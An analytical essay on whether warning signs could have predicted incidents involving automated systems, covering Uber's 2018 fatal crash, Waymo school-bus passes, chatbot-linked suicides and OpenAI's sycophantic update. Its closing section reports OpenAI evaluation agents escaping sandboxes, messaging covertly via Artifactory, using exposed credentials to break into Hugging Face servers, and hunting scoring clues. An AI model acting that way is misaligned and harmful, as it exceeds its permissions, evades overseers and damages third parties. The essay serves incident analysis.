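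In 2025, Dixon and Frase of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed a standard form for reporting AI incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the form would also cover near misses and would record the type of incident, the harm, the people affected, technical data and the context. This would make reports easier to compare, but for a retrospective test the form would also need to record how much people had used the system.

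Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, suggest that the US Securities and Exchange Commission define which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures and major outages. The Future Society, a non-profit, wants a national incident database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). MITRE, another non-profit, opened a site in April 2025 where companies can report AI incidents confidentially. Confidentiality would encourage companies to report, but outsiders could check the reports for warning signs only if MITRE gave them access.

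Collecting near misses could produce more reports than officials can handle. If officials had spent five minutes on each of the 183,420 posts that passed the Observatory's quick check, the work would have taken one person about nine years, and only about one post in 260 would have led to a separate incident. Company reports under a clear definition should be fewer and better than posts on X. The nuclear programme screens out most reports before analysts study the rest in detail. But AI companies could have far more to report, because a popular AI agent may run on millions of computers, while the United States has fewer than a hundred nuclear plants.

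Regulators could reduce the burden by requiring companies to keep standard records of near misses but reading only a sample. If about 10% of deployments had a certain kind of near miss, a random sample of 400 deployments would usually give an estimate within three percentage points of the true figure. That would be enough to estimate a false-positive rate but not to catch a dangerous event in time, so companies would still have to report the most serious near misses straight away.

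McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks a broad reporting duty would be politically difficult because it would increase companies' risk of being sued. He advises governments to start with AI security incidents, for which they already have reporting systems. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements. Starting with security might be quicker, but it would produce no data on chatbots that encourage suicide.

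H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "hazard" and "safety incident" and set out a path to federal reporting. According to Chincholikar and Chawla, no general US rule had required companies to report AI incidents before then.

### Which tests the records can support

Existing collections can show that a warning was public before a particular failure, if the tester uses publication dates. This is often enough to refute a claim that nobody outside the company could have known, but it does not show how reliable the warning was.

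Incident databases can also give a rough estimate of sensitivity. Suppose 30 of 40 serious failures in the AI Incident Database followed an earlier report about the same product. The sensitivity would be 75% for those failures, but probably lower for failures that attracted less press coverage.

Measuring the false-positive rate is the main obstacle, because a product with no known incidents has no entry. Choosing controls from the database would not solve this. If the sign is any earlier report, and the controls are products with only minor incidents on record, every control has the sign and the false-positive rate would be 100%. Because that is higher than the 75% sensitivity, earlier reports would look like evidence of safety. The tester needs a list of comparable products from another source, such as an app store or company register, and must search for reports on all of them in the same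 way.

A reference set like those for drug side effects would be more practical, with one product's type of failure as the control for another's. Every product in the set would have failed in some way, so most would have an incident database entry. But the result would apply only to products that have failed, and there may be too few similar failures to make it precise.

None of the five collections has the data to test for near misses or to show whether a system has become more dangerous per use. Those tests need internal company records and figures on how much people use each system. Outsiders have usage figures for very few AI systems, such as self-driving test cars in California.

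## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

Self-driving cars leave unusually good evidence when they crash, because they record what their sensors detect. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data, video of its safety driver and Uber's records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents. An investigator can therefore compare each supposed warning with what went wrong.

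### What the software detected

The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a lit road at night. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Software's prediction or response |
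|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around it |
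| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounded, and the car planned to slow gradually |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

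The way the software handled emergencies made this worse. When avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software held off braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39, assuming the brakes took full effect immediately.

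### The driver and the missing safeguards

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

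Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled this whenever it drove the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system prevented a collision in 17 simulations and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

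Until autumn 2017, each car had a second operator, who sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second operator, which allowed it to run more cars, and had the driver record the events on a simpler tablet. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the video. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving unit had a technical safety team but no operational safety manager or formal safety plan.

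The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. In a fault tree, the collision could happen only if the software misjudged a pedestrian's path, the driver looked away, and no other system braked in time. An earlier event that shared any of these conditions could be a precursor.

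### Sorting the 37 earlier events

When the NTSB released its evidence in November 2019, Reuters' *Uber's 'self-driving' cars crashed 37 times in 18 months with one fatality* made the number of earlier events sound like a long series of warnings. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what happened in them:

| Earlier event | Number | Condition shared with the Tempe crash |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind | 25 | None evident |
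| Another vehicle sideswiped the Uber car | 8 | None evident |
| A passing pedestrian damaged a stopped Uber car | 2 | None |
| The driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car | 1 | None, since the driver was alert and took over |
| The Uber car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane | 1 | Possibly a misjudged obstacle, with no effective action by the driver |

Only the collision with the bent post resembles the Tempe crash, and the resemblance is weak. The NTSB does not explain whether the software failed to detect the post or detected it and left too little room. Even if the fault was the same in both crashes, Uber would have learned little about pedestrians from one collision with a post.

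The 25 rear-end crashes may even have suggested the wrong fix. Cars that brake unexpectedly are more likely to be hit from behind, so an engineer worried by these crashes might have tried to make the software brake less readily. Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent unnecessary braking, though the NTSB does not link it to the rear-end crashes. The example shows why a count of crashes is a poor guide to which fault needs fixing.

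Rear-end crashes were also common at companies whose cars had not killed anyone. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, reported six crashes in California in September 2017 and said that other vehicles had caused them. A search for any earlier crash would have flagged Cruise as well as Uber.

### Precursors that were not crashes

Sorting by mechanism also brings in events missing from the list of 37. One is the San Francisco red light incident, which is not on the list because the car hit nothing, but there too the human backup failed to stop the car.

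Encounters with jaywalkers resembled the fatal crash more closely than the 37 crashes did. Uber's drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained drivers to expect them. Uber also told drivers to record errors and near misses on the tablet. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so if a driver had needed to brake for a jaywalker on just one trip in 500, there would have been 100 near misses. The NTSB does not say how many near misses Uber recorded, although that number would be more useful than the number of crashes.

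The warning sign that most closely matched the crash was drivers using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors usually checked the in-car video only after someone reported a possible violation, so many more drivers probably broke the policy. Uber never caught the driver in the Tempe crash breaking it, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her video. She had driven the same loop 73 times and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

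Other companies had seen the same problem without a fatal crash. In 2013 Google filmed employees trying out its cars on motorways, and some of them napped, put on make-up or used their phones. Its successor company, Waymo, described this publicly in October 2017. Distraction was therefore a real danger, but nobody could have predicted from it that Uber would be the company to have a fatal crash. Uber could still have reduced the danger cheaply by checking a random sample of its own video each week.

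The NTSB also cites research showing that people monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. Better software could therefore reduce recorded errors while making drivers less prepared for the next one, and an investigator who relied only on the error trend would see an improvement.

### The email sent five days earlier

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, emailed the head of the self-driving unit, its head of software and five other executives and lawyers. Efrati made the email public that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), Miller wrote that test cars had been damaged almost every other day in February, and that one collision per 15,000 miles was too many. He blamed both the technology and the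 drivers.

Damage every other day would mean about 14 events in February, but the records Uber gave the NTSB contain only 37 in 18 months, or about two a month. One likely reason for the difference is that Uber's records cover only cars driving themselves, while Miller may also have counted damage that happened under human control. He may also have included scrapes too minor for Uber's records. If the two counts measure the same thing, Uber's records were badly incomplete.

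In the email, Miller also complained that Uber followed up incidents poorly. Smart Cities Dive reports that he described accidents nobody had promptly investigated, and a car that drove onto a pavement. According to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018), he had reported a near miss in November 2017 and was told that such incidents happened all the time. That may have been accurate, but whoever replied treated the frequency of near misses as reassuring, much as NASA had with foam.

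Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that Miller asked Uber to put a second person back in each car. This request was much more specific than complaints about a weak safety culture, which could fit almost any accident. A second person would probably have made it harder for the operator to watch television for the whole trip, and might have seen Herzberg.

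Uber could have acted on this advice within five days, though that was too little time to rewrite the software. It had 254 drivers and 40 cars in Tempe, so it could have paired its drivers almost immediately by running fewer cars at a time. The email therefore contained a feasible precaution and went to people with the authority to adopt it, although it contained no prediction of this particular crash.

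It is harder to tell whether such an email distinguished Uber from its competitors. Fortune (2019) notes that Cruise used two safety drivers per car. That difference supports Miller's advice, but comparing two companies can't show how much a second driver reduces risk. Waymo, like Uber, had test cars with lone drivers. In June 2018 one of them fell asleep on a California motorway, and the car hit the central barrier.

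Miller also wrote that drivers had to take control every one to three miles, or 333 to 1,000 times per 1,000 miles. Fortune (2017) gives 2016 rates of 18.5 per 1,000 miles at Cruise and 0.2 at Waymo. These figures come from different years and cities, and California did not require companies to count every takeover. Still, Uber's rate was at least 18 times that of either company, which suggests that its software was less mature. Takeovers were also unevenly spaced, since the software had been driving for 19 minutes without one when the car hit Herzberg.

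Nobody has published a comparable set of internal complaints from companies that had no fatal crash. If managers at most of those companies were sending similar emails, Miller's email had little predictive value. The email may still have justified a second driver, because the expense would have been small compared with the harm of a death.

### What mandatory crash reports added

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company must report a crash even if a driver took over at the last moment. NHTSA publishes the reports, so outsiders can now see lists like Uber's without waiting for a fatal crash. In June 2025 the agency stopped requiring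 reports of the most minor collisions.

The order covers only crashes, so it would still miss most of the precursors that mattered in Tempe. Companies do not have to report a car that runs a red light without hitting anything, or a driver whom a supervisor catches watching television. They can also ask NHTSA to withhold their description of a crash as confidential, which may leave too little information to identify the mechanism.

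Even a published description can omit the most important part of an incident. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, so anyone searching them for cars that moved off with a person trapped underneath would have missed this crash. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

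The order does not require companies to publish how far their cars drive, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Uber's cars were driving about 20,000 miles a week in March 2017, according to Fortune. By 2025, Waymo's were driving about 2 million miles a week. At the same crash rate per mile, Waymo would have filed about 100 times as many reports as Uber.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

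Waymo does publish its mileage, and by the end of September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That month, one of them drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and noted that, given how far Waymo's cars had driven, similar incidents had probably happened before.

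In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that cameras on school buses had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including one while a child was still in the road. Five had happened that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for another software update. The district reported more cases afterwards, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. By then, there had been more than 20 illegal passes in Austin, none of which involved a collision.

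These events share a mechanism much more clearly than Uber's 37 crashes did. Each is a near miss for the same accident, in which a car hits a child getting on or off a bus. They also happened again after a software update, which suggested that Waymo had not fully understood or corrected the fault.

The probability of injury on any one pass was still small. A survey by state school-transport officials implies that American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses about 40 million times a school year. Only a few people a year die as a result, very roughly one per 10 million passes. Waymo's cars may have been more or less dangerous than human drivers here. As with the stuck valves before Three Mile Island, 20 harmless passes can't settle the question, because they are consistent with a risk as high as 14% per pass.

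Miles are also a poor denominator for this fault. Waymo's cars drove around 28 million miles nationally from mid-August to 20 November 2025, so Austin's 19 illegal passes would amount to about 0.7 per million miles. But that rate divides passes seen by one district's cameras by miles driven in several cities. A better denominator would be the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in Austin. The 19 passes would be about 1% of 2,000 such encounters, or about 0.1% of 20,000. The same calculation for human drivers on the same roads would show whether Waymo's cars were unusually dangerous.

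On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact. NHTSA began investigating whether the car had been cautious enough for a street outside a school.

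The school-bus reports match this injury only under a broader description, such as failing to allow for children hidden behind stopped vehicles. People could easily treat the reports as warnings because both involved Waymo cars and schoolchildren, but the car in Santa Monica had no school bus to stop for, and Waymo says the car reacted as soon as the child appeared. An investigator would have to choose the broader description before the injury, then count how often Waymo's cars drove past schools at similar speeds without hitting anyone.

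Mileage can give a rough idea of how likely a coincidence was. Waymo's cars drove about 35 million miles between the Atlanta incident and the Santa Monica injury. If such injuries happened once per 100 million miles on average, for reasons unrelated to school buses, the chance of at least one in that period would be about 30%.

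## Chatbots and users at risk of suicide

Chatbots, like Uber's test cars, can leave a detailed record of what happened before a death, because their developers can store every message. Outsiders usually see that record only if somebody sues. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old ChatGPT user, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and the public learned about his conversations when his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August.

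An investigator can test whether earlier reports gave warning by setting a cut-off date of 10 April 2025. A suicide counts as a failure if a chatbot allegedly encouraged or helped the user, and a published report that a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm counts as a warning sign. Anyone writing these definitions now already knows about the Raine case, so the test is only a rough check.

### What was public before the death

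The AI Incident Database has at least four entries from before the cut-off that fit the sign fully or partly:

| Case | Event | First public report | Added to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian user of Eliza, a chatbot on the Chai app | Suicide, date not given | Late March 2023 | 2023, probably April or later |
| Sewell Setzer III, 14, a Character.AI user in Florida | Suicide, 28 February 2024 | Lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | October or November 2024 |
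| Google's Gemini told a user "Please die" | November 2024 | November 2024 | By 7 December 2024 |
| 17-year-old Character.AI user in Texas | Alleged encouragement of self-harm during 2024 | December 2024 | Probably December 2024 |

The Belgian man had talked with the chatbot Eliza for six weeks, partly about his fears over climate change. AI Incident Database's *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot* dates the incident to 27 March 2023, about when newspapers first reported it. Schwartz and Lam's list of new entries for March 2023 does not include the case. Setzer had become attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to the dates in AI Incident Database's *Character.ai Chatbot Allegedly Influenced Teen User Toward Suicide*, his mother sued 237 days after he died. Atherton listed the case among the additions for October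 and November 2024.

Nobody died in the other two cases. Gemini sent its message during a conversation about ageing, according to the AI Incident Database entry *Google's Gemini Allegedly Generates Threatening Response in Routine Query*, so the case provides little evidence of how chatbots respond to people who are already suicidal. The Texas case is more relevant. The database's entry *Character.AI users* describes a lawsuit alleging that chatbots encouraged an autistic teenager to harm himself. Another entry, *Character.AI Chatbots Allegedly Impersonating Licensed Therapists and Encouraging Harmful Behaviors*, concerns a warning from the American Psychological Association to federal regulators. That entry relies on the Florida and Texas cases, so counting it as a separate event would count them twice.

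The OECD's monitor also lists Setzer's death twice, as *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (6 November 2024) and *14-Year-Old’s Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (4 December 2024).

An investigator would have to leave out the death of Sophie Rottenberg, another ChatGPT user. She died earlier in 2025, but her mother did not make the chatbot's role public until 18 August, according to the AI Incident Database's *Family Reportedly Discovers ChatGPT Logs Detailing Suicidal Ideation Prior to Daughter's Death*.

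### How closely the earlier cases matched

Both earlier deaths were public before Adam told ChatGPT that he was thinking about suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that he allegedly did so in December 2024, although the notes in the AI Incident Database give January 2025. All three cases involved long, personal conversations in which a chatbot allegedly worsened the user's state of mind.

None of the four entries in the table involved ChatGPT, but a careless search for earlier deaths linked to ChatGPT could turn up the Belgian man's. The *Brussels Times* reported in an early headline that he had been talking to ChatGPT. OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) correctly names GPT-J, a freely available model that OpenAI did not make, but then describes Eliza as "ChatGPT-based".

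If a warning sign had to concern the same product, these entries would have counted as warnings for Character.AI and Gemini but not for ChatGPT. If a report about any chatbot counted, every chatbot company had a warning sign by April 2025, so nobody could have used it to tell whose product would be involved next. It could still raise the estimated risk for all of them, just as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse was a warning for every plant with a similar design.

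Users can turn a general assistant into a confidant, as the complaint says Adam did with ChatGPT after first using it for schoolwork. This weakens a reply OpenAI might make, that ChatGPT belonged to a different class from Eliza and Setzer's chatbot, which played companions. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus.

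In the Belgian case, reporters at the newspaper *De Standaard* tried the same chatbot technology and found that it could encourage suicide, which was a warning regardless of why the man had died. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* (2023) reports that Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called the death "a serious precedent". Chai then added a feature that directed users to a suicide hotline, but Futurism's *Appalling Tragedy* reports that testers at *Vice* soon found the chatbot could still encourage suicide.

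Test conversations are much easier to learn from than deaths, because anyone can repeat them on many chatbots and count the failures. If *De Standaard*'s reporters had run the same 100 conversations on ten products, they would have had the controls that the incident databases lack.

### What OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged

In their *First Amended Complaint*, Adam's parents sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Tech Justice Law (2025), which represents the family, says ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" Adam in planning his death.

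According to the complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm content, 181 with a confidence score above 50% and 23 above 90%. The complaint also counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The last figure is ambiguous, since a reply urging him to call a suicide hotline would presumably count as a mention.

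If these allegations are accurate, the flags were internal precursors that nobody outside OpenAI could have acted on before the lawsuit. OpenAI's software produced them, but the figures don't show whether any employee saw them. The complaint argues that this is part of the failure. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or flagged messages for human review, and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

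The flags are much more specific than the earlier news stories because they concern the person who died. An investigator would still need to know how many other users had as many flags and what happened to them. Lawyers for one family can't provide that comparison, but OpenAI could from its own records.

The amended complaint adds that OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for discussing suicide in the year before the death, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report listed in the AI Incident Database. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, from the opinion newsletter Orlins, says that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, after one of these changes. A single user's history can't separate the effect of a rule change from that of a worsening illness. A better test would compare the harmful replies that thousands of users received before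 and after each change.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he'd had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and had repeatedly sought help from people who ignored him. It also says the complaint quotes his chats selectively, but outsiders can't check this because the full logs are under seal. According to Orlins, OpenAI claims that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

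On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its software sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were. The post confirms that this type of failure was real, but it does not establish what happened in Adam's case.

The encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* describes the case as ongoing. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the Florida case in January 2026, so it ended without a verdict on causation (The New York Times, *Google and Character.AI to Settle Lawsuit Over Teenager's Death*, 2026).

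### More than a million users a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) put this at more than one million people. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million.

This estimate allows a rough calculation of how well one week's conversations could predict a death. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at that rate, about 1,400 of them would die in a typical week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. If all of them had shown explicit signs that week, the likelihood ratio would be well over 600, far higher than that of the news reports in the refund example. But the predictive value for a death that week would still be only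 about 0.12%, or roughly 1 in 860.

The right response depends on how much harm and work it would involve. Sending the police to more than a million homes a week would do great harm, while showing a helpline number would do little harm and take almost no work. Human review falls between the two. If it took five minutes per person, reviewing 1.2 million people a week would occupy about 2,500 full-time staff. OpenAI could review far fewer by starting with users who had dozens of high-confidence flags over several months, as Adam allegedly did. Reviewers would also read very private conversations, which might discourage some people from talking about suicide at all.

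The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already thinking about suicide, and OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society. The count also includes some false positives.

A count of deaths doesn't show causation either. Most of the 1,400 weekly deaths in the calculation above would leave a chat history, since the people who died were users. Some of those histories would contain messages about suicide, however ChatGPT had replied. If conversations with ChatGPT contributed to 100 deaths a year but prevented 300, the courts would hear about some of the deaths it contributed to but wouldn't hear about any it prevented.

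The number of lawsuits also depends on how many families think to check a chatbot's records. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, according to Thubron. Orlins says four concerned suicides and three harmful delusions. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports another from 2026. Publicity about the Raine case may have led these families to check the records, so the increase is weak evidence that deaths were becoming more common.

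Detecting an effect would be hard even with a complete count of deaths. If 1,400 users die in an average week, chance alone will often move the total by as much as 75 in either direction, so a change to ChatGPT that caused 50 extra deaths in one week could go unnoticed. The transcripts of a single case can still give good reason to think a chatbot contributed to that death, although they can't show how often this happens.

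The rate of harmful replies would be a more direct measure of the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI estimates that, in conversations about self-harm, an update reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65%. It gives no absolute rate for real use, so the fall could have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also used automated grading on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations. It rated 91% of the new model's replies as meeting its standards, up from 77% for the previous version.

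Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a good reply. Those who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If they had judged half of the replies undesirable, their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.42 to 0.54.

### The over-agreeable update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI clearly saw the problem by 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. Adam Raine died 13 days before the release, so the update can't have contributed to his death.

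The update allows a second retrospective test, in which the failure is a release that OpenAI had to withdraw. According to OpenAI's review, the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

The good results were weaker evidence than they appeared. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI then tested the update partly by asking whether users liked it, so the test could favour sycophantic answers for the same reason the training had.

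The testers' impressions are hard to judge without knowing how often they had similar doubts about releases that caused no trouble. OpenAI says its experts try every new model before launch, so it may have records of those doubts. In its review, OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the sycophantic update was one of them, there were only four others to compare it with.

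Even if testers had raised no concerns about those four harmless updates, that would prove little. They would have a 5% chance of raising none even if they had a 53% chance of calling each harmless update slightly off. If they had complained about two of the four, the likelihood ratio would be at most 2.

The complaint was also vague. Some testers were mainly concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The phrase "slightly off" would have seemed just as accurate a warning if the update had made ChatGPT rude or evasive, so reading it as a warning about sycophancy after the rollback relies on hindsight.

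Willison (2025), a software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the testers. He wrote this after the rollback, when outcome bias could make the decision look worse than it was. A better criticism is that OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no specific test for it before release. The right type of failure had been identified in those discussions, but not in the testers' impressions. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* also emphasises the missing test.

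Delaying the release to write such a test might have been worthwhile even if the testers' doubts were weak evidence. Suppose the other four updates had caused no serious trouble. Someone who knew only that, and reasoned as in the shuttle foam example, would estimate about a 17% chance that the next update would cause trouble. If a delay was certain to reveal the fault, it would be worthwhile as long as it did less than about a sixth as much harm as a bad release.

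OpenAI has since said it will block releases because of testers' concerns even when the measurements look good. Whether this is a good policy depends on how many harmless releases it delays. Recording how likely testers think a failure is before each launch would help OpenAI find out. But at five major updates a year, collecting 20 cases would take four years, and probably only a few would be failures.

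### Foreseeing a type of failure

The Belgian and Florida cases were warnings that a chatbot could encourage suicidal thoughts during weeks or months of personal conversation. The Florida and Texas cases also showed that the users might be children. *Vice*'s tests suggested that adding a hotline message might not be enough. Nothing in these reports indicated that Adam Raine in particular was at risk, or that he would die in April 2025.

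Someone can be nearly certain that a type of failure will occur and still have almost no chance of predicting who will suffer it. Suppose that each of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week has a one-in-a-million chance of dying that week with ChatGPT as a contributing factor. About 62 such deaths would be expected each year, and the chance of at least one in any given month would be over 99%. Yet each person's weekly risk would be too small for anyone to predict who would die.

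Many precautions require foreseeing only the kind of harm that might occur. After the Character.AI lawsuit, OpenAI could have tested how ChatGPT responded to suicidal teenagers over hundreds of messages without knowing which teenager would be at risk next. Courts in negligence cases also usually ask whether a company could have foreseen this kind of harm, without requiring it to foresee the exact event. The two earlier deaths are therefore relevant to whether OpenAI took enough care, even though they could not have been used to predict Adam's.

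Internal records can show that a general warning applies to a particular person. If the complaint's figures are right, OpenAI's systems had information indicating that Adam was at much higher risk than an average user. They still couldn't have predicted the day he would die. OpenAI has since said that recognising risks that become clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

OpenAI has had a public warning about ChatGPT itself, rather than another company's chatbot, since the Raine lawsuit in August 2025. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, and his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI became public that October. They allege that 23 days before he died, he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that OpenAI never alerted them, as LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports. Tech Justice Law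 (2026) announced this lawsuit together with two others. The allegations remain unproven, but if they are accurate, OpenAI had 23 days in which to contact an adult, whether or not it could have predicted when Mathias would die.

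## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company published a dated account of what its staff had noticed beforehand. An investigator can use this account to ask who saw each sign, how long before the break-in they saw it, and what they could have done in that time. In the Raine case, OpenAI's internal warnings became public only because Adam's parents sued.

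### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. For these tests, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. On 8 July, agents got onto the internet and began leaving one another messages on Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages.

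Two days later, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the company's own systems on 19 July, and the next day staff found evidence linking the alert to the intrusion.

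The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They wrongly expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained those answers, and searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring.

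### What OpenAI's staff saw beforehand

For this test, the failure is the compromise of Hugging Face's own servers, which began on 11 July. OpenAI's report contains these earlier signs:

| Date | Event | Who noticed | Days before 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said | 60 |
| About 26 May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | 46 |
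| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who let the evaluation run | 14 |
| 5 July | After an outage the night before, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Incident responders and their leaders | 6 |

The note of 12 May gave no useful warning, because nobody is known to have read it at the time. OpenAI's staff probably had at most 46 days' warning before the break-in. OpenAI has traced the first stray file that agents left on Artifactory to 20 April, but counting from that date would overstate the warning as 82 days.

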